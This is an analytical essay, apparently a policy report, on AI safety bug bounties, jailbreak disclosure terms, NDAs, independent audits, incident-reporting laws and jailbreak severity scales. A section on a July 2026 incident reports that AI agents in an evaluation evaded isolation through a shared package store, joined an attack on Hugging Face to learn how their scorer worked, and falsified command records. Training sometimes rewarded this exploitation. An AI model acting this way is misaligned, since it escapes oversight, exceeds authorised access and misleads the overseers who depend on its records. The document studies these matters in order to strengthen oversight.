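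When OpenAI raised the reward three months later, it kept the NDA, which prevented the public from learning anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy until a lab has fixed a flaw, but argue that labs' NDAs go further than safety requires and mainly protect the labs' reputations.

Comments on a website are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, and the commenters may not be typical of security practitioners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have their own proposal to promote, a third-party clearing house for jailbreak reports. Still, the reaction matters because a bounty needs these people to take part. It is also slightly awkward for the critics, because if the programme was meant to improve OpenAI's image, it seems to have failed with much of this audience, though it may have worked better with legislators or journalists.

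### What the charge has to show

Critics who call a bounty public relations need to show that it changes the company's image more than its conduct or the public's knowledge. Showing that the company wanted good publicity isn't enough. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels save the hotels money on laundry, but Scholl, who uses them as an example of greenwashing, still guesses that they do slightly more good than harm.

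A company's concern for its reputation can even make it more open. Anthropic now runs an unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which is far less restrictive than its biological bounty. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because it badly needed to look credible after the US government reportedly caused access to its model Claude Fable 5 to be suspended. If they're right, concern for its reputation led Anthropic to create a better programme than the one it had designed for biology.

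Conduct is harder to judge than motive, because the labs hold most of the evidence. Neither critics nor supporters can prove whether a lab acts on its bounty reports. It seems fair to expect more of the lab, since it could settle much of the argument by publishing a few numbers. But its silence doesn't prove the charge, because it might say nothing on the advice of cautious lawyers rather than because it has repaired very little.

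### Real flaws and real repairs

A company that launches a bounty purely for publicity still has to let people attack its model, and some of them may succeed. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such testing finds no real flaws, but a weaker one to Moussouris, who criticised companies for buying real bugs and then not fixing them.

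The best-documented repairs to AI safeguards came from outside testing that wasn't part of a bounty, which weakens supporters' argument that bounties lead to repairs. Between May and August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some of them led to engineering fixes.

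This shows that OpenAI can fix safety flaws that outsiders find and tell the public about the fixes without revealing the attack, but not that bounty reports get the same treatment. The institute's testers had regular meetings with OpenAI's engineers and configurations built specially for them, and a bounty hunter has no right to either. OpenAI's July announcement included no comparable count of reports or fixes for its bio bounty.

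Feffer and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after the researchers published their paper, which they did 90 days after first notifying the company. Most of the vulnerabilities in the other jailbreaking papers that Feffer and colleagues looked at had persisted. If publication prompted OpenAI to act, an NDA with no end date removes that pressure.

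Labs also have a good answer to the complaint that they choose narrow challenges. A fixed set of questions gives a definite result, and a broad brief doesn't guarantee broad testing. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers who were short of time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A lab that wants to know whether one method can defeat its biological safeguards has good reason to limit the challenge to that question.

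OpenAI has changed the questions, the conditions and the product under test from round to round, so even if it had published every result, outsiders couldn't have used them to judge whether its safeguards were getting better. A bounty can establish that nobody got five particular questions answered with one prompt in Codex, but it would be misleading to advertise this as proof that the model is safe.

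Safety bounties are more than public relations, since they can find real flaws that labs can repair. The critics have a stronger case about credit. A lab can collect praise for launching a bounty before anyone has found a flaw, and it never has to report the results. Reporting them would carry little risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to see how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long each takes to fix, and none of those figures would help anyone build a weapon.

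## The case that bounties cannot replace internal testing and independent audit

Even if a lab published every bounty result, the public would learn only about what bounty hunters can reach, usually a finished product with its safeguards in place. The worst problems may lie elsewhere, such as in a model that only the lab's staff use or a manager's decision to cut testing short. Critics therefore say bounties can't replace a lab's own testing or an independent audit. They also worry that companies and governments will do less of both because bounties exist. There is strong evidence that bounties miss a great deal, but little evidence that they reduce other checks.

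### What a bounty hunter can't see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed proposal for independent audits. Auditors would check a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 report that proposed safety bounties, now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits.

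The table compares a bounty hunter in today's programmes, a lab's own red team, and an auditor with the access that Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

| | Bounty hunter | Internal red team | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released product | Yes, within the bounty's scope | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased models | Rarely | Yes, if the company assigns them | Yes, for the systems under audit |
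| Models with safeguards removed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training records | No | Yes, if the company allows it | Samples of logs and data |
| The company's own use of its models | No | Partly | Yes, including records of computing use |
| Staff decisions | No | Those the team hears about | Decision records and interviews |
| Basis of pay | Qualifying flaws | Salary | Should not depend on the result |

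A lab's own testers have the most access, but they work for the company whose product they might delay. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also think outsiders are more likely to question assumptions that a close-knit team has stopped noticing. For example, government testers in the UK and the US have found safety problems in a model before its release, and its developer then addressed them.

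An honest bounty round can still mislead people who treat the result as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only a part. A lab may have many models in use, including research models and versions with fewer restrictions for particular customers, and the one in the bounty may be the best behaved. The lab may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the round ends. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still cause harm when it works as an agent over many steps. Anyone who stole the model could also run it without the safeguards that the bounty hunters had tested.

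Auditors can make the same mistake if they see too little. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show readers how much an auditor had checked and how much they had taken on trust.

| Level | Length | Access | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with classifiers on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Possible now |
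| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to models' inner workings; samples of training logs; decision records; past incidents; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

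Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception by the company. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

Today's bounties don't meet even AAL-1, because participants can't switch off the classifiers, compare versions of the model or read internal documents. SecureBio came closer to that level in its pre-release tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model.

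### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these differences in access can matter. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents try to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages.

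METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI agents, investigated what followed with help from Redwood Research, another safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently mostly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

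A bounty hunter could hardly have found any of this. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, was a research prototype the company did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers for the evaluation. The behaviour also arose among tens of thousands of agents working at the same time on OpenAI's own computers, a setup no one could reproduce from an ordinary customer account.

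METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited written reasoning. This access let them trace how agents found the message board and what reasons the agents gave for joining the attack. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a command, though only in small tests.

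Still, OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the material they reviewed dated from the last week of that period. OpenAI had already said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it, including for its own researchers.

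OpenAI did look into the training itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. Training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead used a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. This may be the most useful finding for preventing another incident, and it came from training records that METR had no permission to examine.

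But having every transcript and training log didn't make OpenAI's own oversight adequate. Fortune (2026) reported that the company didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. This supports having outsiders examine internal records as well as finished products. According to The Decoder, METR had called in July for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

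After METR published its report, researchers with no special access found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited the discovery, asked whether the company had restricted METR's access, and called for mandatory independent audits. METR's agreed questions didn't include whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, so the discovery filled a gap that OpenAI's terms had left. It supports the argument behind bounties that many independent people will look where a small official team doesn't, although it wasn't itself a bounty submission.

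### Whether bounties crowd out other checks

A bounty might displace other checks by using up money or staff, or by persuading people that they have done enough. Using up money is the least likely of these. By the time of the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's public safety programme had paid six rewards, totalling at most $45,000. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, in a six-day investigation of one incident. At that rate, the rewards would have covered less than a day.

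Staff time spent on bounty reports is hard to replace, because the people who can judge a report about biological weapons are probably the same people a lab needs for its own tests. But labs don't publish how many hours their staff spend on these reports, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem is.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published some evidence on whether companies with bounties do less other safety work. In 2025, it compared what seven companies offered to people who found universal jailbreaks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) later graded nine companies, based on seven experts' judgements of evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the seven companies' 2025 bounties alongside their 2026 grades.

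| Company | Programme in 2025 | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | Early access for safety researchers, with no announced payments | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Paid for some kinds of abuse, but not jailbreaks | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | Paid for privacy and security flaws only | D+ | D+ | D+ |
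| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | D- | F | F |
| xAI | None | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | None | F | F | F |

The four companies with some kind of programme all ranked above the three with none. If programmes and grades were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 35. That figure depends on counting OpenAI, whose early-access scheme wasn't really a bounty. Even so, companies with bounties generally seem to do more of the other safety work, which is the opposite of what we would expect if bounties simply replaced that work.

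But comparing these companies can't show what bounties cause. A company whose leaders care about safety, or whose critics watch it closely, is more likely both to run a bounty and to do the other things that earn good grades. The comparison is also slightly circular, because the institute treats bounties as a sign of good practice, using them as an indicator in 2025 and listing Meta's bounties for catastrophic risks among that company's achievements in 2026. Above all, displacement is a claim about what the same company would have done without a bounty. Anthropic could rank first and still have commissioned fewer audits than it would have without its bounty.

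OpenAI's grades over time offer limited evidence on whether a bounty displaces other safety work. The company opened its public safety bounty in March 2026, and its overall grade fell from C+ in the institute's December 2025 index to C in July 2026. The bounty may not explain the fall, since xAI and DeepSeek, which had no bounty in 2025, fell from D to F over the same period. OpenAI also took the lead in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wider range of outside testers, and outside testing is the work a bounty would be most likely to displace.

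The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of them blamed their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. These are the four companies with programmes in the table, but that is probably weak evidence about bounties, because several of the lower-ranked companies had never published a full safety framework and so had fewer promises to break.

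Companies can reply that they offer bounties in addition to other checks, and their conduct partly supports this. Anthropic, which has run safety bounties since 2024, also commits to third-party audits in its safety framework. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning, though the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report. Advocates of audits also see the two as compatible. Brundage and colleagues describe bounties as a continuing form of penetration testing and want auditors to use the same adversarial approach.

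This reply is fairly convincing about the companies' intentions, but it leaves open how customers, journalists or legislators respond to a bounty. Someone who reads only the headline may believe that outsiders have checked far more than they have.

### What the law requires anyway

Bounties did not persuade Illinois legislators that audits were unnecessary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. OpenAI made its bio bounty permanent in the same month. It also endorsed the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so having a bounty didn't lead it to oppose compulsory audits there.

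Under the Act, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and keep them confidential. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that civil penalties for breaking the Act's main rules can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

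A bounty could not count as this audit, because the Act forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the results, and a bounty hunter is paid only for results. A fixed fee stops a company from paying more for a clean report, but it also means the auditor earns nothing extra for finding a serious flaw. A bounty can still supply that incentive.

The Illinois audit is also narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditor must check whether the company has published the required documents and followed its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the purpose as confirming compliance with the companies' "own standards". A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it might therefore pass.

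California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law both set a 72-hour deadline for reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. New York initially passed an audit requirement, but the final law omitted it, the NYU centre notes. Critics looking for a real case of bounties displacing audits could start there. A letter in which a lab offered its bounty as a reason to drop the requirement would be much better evidence than a table of grades.

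In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). Companies can also sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This goes beyond what California or New York requires, but testing a model is not the same as auditing the company that built it.

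Incident reporting laws cover some of what bounties miss, since a company must report on its own systems even if no outsider could have tested them. But their definitions are open to dispute. In Illinois, a model's deception of its developer counts as a critical incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents in July were in an evaluation of hacking, not deception. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they tried to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Had the law been in force, OpenAI could have argued that it had no deception incident to report.

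### The limits of audits

Audits have their own problems, including cost. METR's $400,000 covered only the computing for six days of work. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Pre-release tests are becoming more expensive too. In the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the head of one testing company said a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

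Outside testers often get poor access to models. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several testing groups may have to share one connection with a usage cap, so they cannot test thoroughly in the time available. Companies have good reasons to protect their secrets, but other industries with dangerous or valuable technology still let inspectors in. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems.

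The hardest problem is who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting scandals showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Illinois bans financial ties between developer and auditor but still lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest making auditors disclose their financial relationships, preventing companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor. They also want alternatives to having the audited company pay.

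Even an auditor who takes no fee may depend on the company. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but it needs labs to keep inviting it to investigate. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from seeking outside investigations. They wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and redacting, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the report discloses every removal that was important to its conclusions.

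A bounty hunter has less to lose than an auditor by annoying a lab, and usually attacks the system that customers use, while an auditor may test a copy that differs from it in ways nobody has noticed or mentioned. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to check that the two match, but warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. A bounty that stays open could catch a safeguard that breaks after the audit, if the company has kept that safeguard in scope.

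## What outsiders learn from the programmes

When a bounty programme uncovers a broken safeguard, the public doesn't learn of it until someone publishes the result. Companies disclose a fair amount about which flaws outsiders may report, but much less about what outsiders have found, how serious it was and how long the repairs took.

### Which flaws companies accept

The fullest survey of the rules, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), covers the AI industry as a whole. The researchers studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from lists by the technology research firm Gartner to exclude companies that merely used "AI" in their advertising. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for each company's reporting policy, and traced how the policies had changed up to August 2025.

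The study found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address, for 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% offered money for at least some flaws. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers, the group that includes the frontier labs, did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a reporting channel.

The table shows how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded some common kinds of flaw.

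| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a company's model ("model extraction") | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements made up by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are shares of a small number of mentions, not of all companies. Jailbreaks came up only 11 times, so at most three of the 264 companies explicitly accepted them. Some of the others may accept them in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI.

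Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threatened data or their own property. Piao and colleagues suggest that model extraction is nearly always in scope because the company could lose valuable intellectual property. They also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on the press, so it probably has too many newsworthy failures and too few quiet security breaches, but the gap is still very wide.

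Outsiders can learn from what a programme excludes. Google explains in its rules that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks fully "may be completely infeasible". This is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's safeguards, but few would think to look for it in a bounty programme's rules.

Policies that mentioned AI were clearer than the rest in several ways. Of these, 67% offered safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% gave a response time, compared with 31%. But they were hardly more likely to have disclosure rules (56% compared with 50%). Researchers could often find out what to report and when to expect an answer, but nearly half of the policies had no rules on whether they could discuss the flaw afterwards.

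Piao and colleagues couldn't examine what happens inside private bounties, and they finished before OpenAI opened its public safety programme, so their figures understate what frontier labs will pay for. It is still unclear how OpenAI would treat a dangerous jailbreak under the newer programme. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* announcement gives examples of excluded jailbreaks, but these produce only rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine.

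### Where the reports go

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran four of them, and the rest belonged to security agencies, incident databases and other bodies. Nine systems had some route to making a report public, eight had arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations, and only three let people report anonymously.

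These totals make the labs look slightly more open than they are. Three of the four company systems had a route to publication, but all three dealt with vulnerabilities. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, had no route to publication and no arrangement for sharing reports. The existing routes may also see little use, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

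Many of the AI researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several different forms, and the forms in the survey ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Google sends people who find jailbreaks to feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could complain about a particular response but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

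FLARE-AI is also the name of a free tool that Longpre and colleagues built in response. A person describes a flaw once, and the tool sends a standard report to the developers, agencies and databases they choose. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, an approach that draws on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper on flaw disclosure by Longpre and others. The tool makes it easier to tell companies about a flaw, but it doesn't keep or publish the reports, so it is up to the finder and the recipients to tell anyone else.

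### What the NDAs keep secret

Outsiders learn least from the private bounty programmes on biological misuse, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's NDAs cover nearly everything a participant finds and have no published end date. Anthropic says its programme aims, among other things, to continuously assess how well its safeguards work and to test whether its monitoring detects attacks. Customers and governments would like to know the results of both, but the programme's terms do not commit Anthropic to publishing them.

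The labs have a good reason for some of this secrecy. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it until the company repairs the safeguard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help designing explosives and planning attacks. The answers a jailbreak produces may be more dangerous than the jailbreak, because instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the model is repaired. Publishing a lab's test questions could also do damage by showing readers which steps experts worry about most.

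There is a case for keeping a jailbreak secret even after one company has fixed it. The same method may work on other companies' models, and publishing it could help someone attack those models before their developers know about it. A later update might also undo the fix.

But the same fact counts against the labs' NDAs as written, because a finder who knows that a second company's model is vulnerable isn't clearly free to warn that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe such warnings as legally ambiguous. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms make no exception for these warnings, or for telling a government about the flaw.

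The lab that receives the report can pass on the warning itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged for its members to share this kind of information. The public doesn't know how much they share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the labs to disclose it.

The dangers of publication depend a great deal on what someone publishes. The table gives a rough judgement for a biological jailbreak.

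| What someone might publish | Danger before the repair | Danger after the repair | What outsiders would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's harmful answers | High | High | How much the jailbreak could help an attacker |
| The full prompt | High | Lower, unless it works on other models | Exactly how the safeguard failed |
| A general description of the method | Moderate | Low | Which defences need work |
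| The number and severity of jailbreaks | Low | Low | How strong the safeguards are |
| The time each repair took | Does not apply | Low | How quickly the lab acts |

Anthropic's NDA forbids participants from disclosing anything in the table without permission, and OpenAI's appears to do the same. But such an NDA restricts only the participants, so either lab could publish the figures in the last two rows at any time.

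Labs follow different rules when they find flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy sets deadlines, and the one for high-severity flaws will fall from 90 days to 30 for flaws it reports from January 2027, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. OpenAI writes in its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* that it generally won't take part in bug bounties when it reports a flaw, which also lets it avoid any secrecy terms they carry. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws in its own systems, encourages researchers to work with other AI companies too.

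Jailbreaks are harder to fix permanently than software flaws, so a deadline that suits software might not suit them. But Anthropic allows itself to extend the deadline when a patch is unusually complex, and a bounty programme could do the same.

### Anthropic's two sets of terms

Anthropic already runs its cyber jailbreak programme on much more open terms. The table compares it with the biological bounty.

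| | Biological bounty | Cyber jailbreak programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | People whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes, with no published end date | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected companies | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes |
| Severity standard | Internal rubric | Anthropic has published a draft scale |

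Outside pressure may explain the difference, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe, but openness may also do more good in cybersecurity. A defender who learns about a software flaw can repair it, and Anthropic notes that security experts have long thought disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. There is no equally quick repair in biology, so a lab has good reason to guard biological findings more closely. That justifies keeping prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a participant can't say, a year after the repair, that they found a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic took six weeks to fix it.

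The cyber programme has its own weaknesses. It covers only Fable 5. Finders have to coordinate publication with Anthropic, and a company could delay publication by repeatedly asking for more time unless the rules set a limit. The lack of payment may also put off people who can earn money elsewhere. A lab can both pay finders and let them publish, as OpenAI's 2024 security rules provided.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offers a public form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a CBRN jailbreak, though the form's stated scope does not cover chemical or nuclear weapons. The page mentions no NDA, but it also mentions no payment, deadline for a repair or plan to publish, so the form gives the public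 no way to learn about a reported jailbreak.

### Private grades and a public scale

Outsiders couldn't learn much from a count of jailbreaks if they couldn't tell the serious ones from the trivial. Anthropic and OpenAI both grade biological submissions privately, so one lab might treat a jailbreak as an emergency while the other considers it minor. Labs also have a reason to give low severity grades, since they like to announce that their models have withstood outside attack.

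Conventional security has a public standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for rating the severity of software flaws. Piao and colleagues found four companies, including Microsoft and Google, that have published similar severity ratings designed for AI flaws.

In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the scale is meant to help developers sort new findings, release capable models more safely, and describe risks consistently to governments and industry. It doesn't list informing the public as a purpose, although a published scale could help with that.

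Graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | One method works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the method into an attack? | The model does most of the work |
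| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the method? | The method is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The four scores add up to a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it, so outsiders would learn little about a lab's worst flaws from its average score. Graders may raise the calculated level, for example because nobody can repair the flaw soon, but they may not lower it. The lab can still play down a finding by giving it low marks on the four scores.

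A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a higher rating. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

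Rating flaws against what other companies' models can already do is a sensible way to decide which report to deal with first, but an awkward way to measure safeguards. A lab's ratings could improve because other companies had released more capable models, even if its own safeguards still failed just as badly.

Secrecy can also lower a jailbreak's score, because it gets zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and full marks if it is public. The same flaw could therefore be rated lower when someone reports it through a bounty with an NDA than when someone posts it on social media. To compare labs fairly, readers would need the score on each axis, the date, and a list of the tools the graders used for comparison.

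In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system of its own. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the system to CVSS and reports that it also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. A standard from an industry body may spread further than one lab's draft. Either system would make the labs' findings easier to compare, but only if someone publishes the ratings.

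### Ways to publish results safely

Openness is easiest when the findings aren't dangerous. Twitter's 2021 bounty on its image-cropping algorithm, which Longpre and colleagues list among the early bias bounties, was open at nearly every stage. Twitter released the code and the scoring rubric, and announced the winners publicly. First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student, who showed that the algorithm tended to favour faces he had altered to look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Outsiders could see what was wrong and how Kulynych had shown it. But Twitter risked little by being open, because it had already begun showing uncropped photos and nobody could make a weapon out of the result.

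Contests run by a third party can show outsiders how several companies compare, which a lab's own bounty can't. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes for Gray Swan's October contest on prompt injection. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in its first contest, in 2024, testers broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, he said, though clever testers could usually break them within about a day.

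An outside organiser doesn't guarantee openness, though. Gray Swan also runs private contests for frontier labs, in which vetted participants sign NDAs and sometimes attack models without guardrails. Gray Swan depends on the labs as sponsors and customers. Its public contests are also easier to run openly because participants can hijack an agent in a simulated environment without extracting information about biological weapons.

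FAR.AI, the organisation that Gleave runs, has published results on more dangerous subjects. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts. Customers can learn a good deal about a model's safeguards from such an estimate, and although attackers can learn which model to try first, they don't learn how to break it.

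Such results go out of date quickly. Five days after FAR.AI published the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had elicited help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted attack.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs for the labs' own bounties. Prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the lab had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected labs.

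The hard case is a biological jailbreak that still works when the disclosure period ends. In conventional security, the threat of full publication makes companies fix flaws faster. That threat is much weaker here because the lab knows a responsible researcher wouldn't publish a working way to get help with a biological weapon. The researcher could still announce that a serious jailbreak had gone unrepaired for 90 days. That might encourage a few attackers to look for it, but it would put some pressure on the lab and let governments ask questions.

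Publishing a rubric is less risky than publishing a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an expert in the field to judge whether a submission meets the standard. A lab could provide that detail without revealing its questions or the correct answers.

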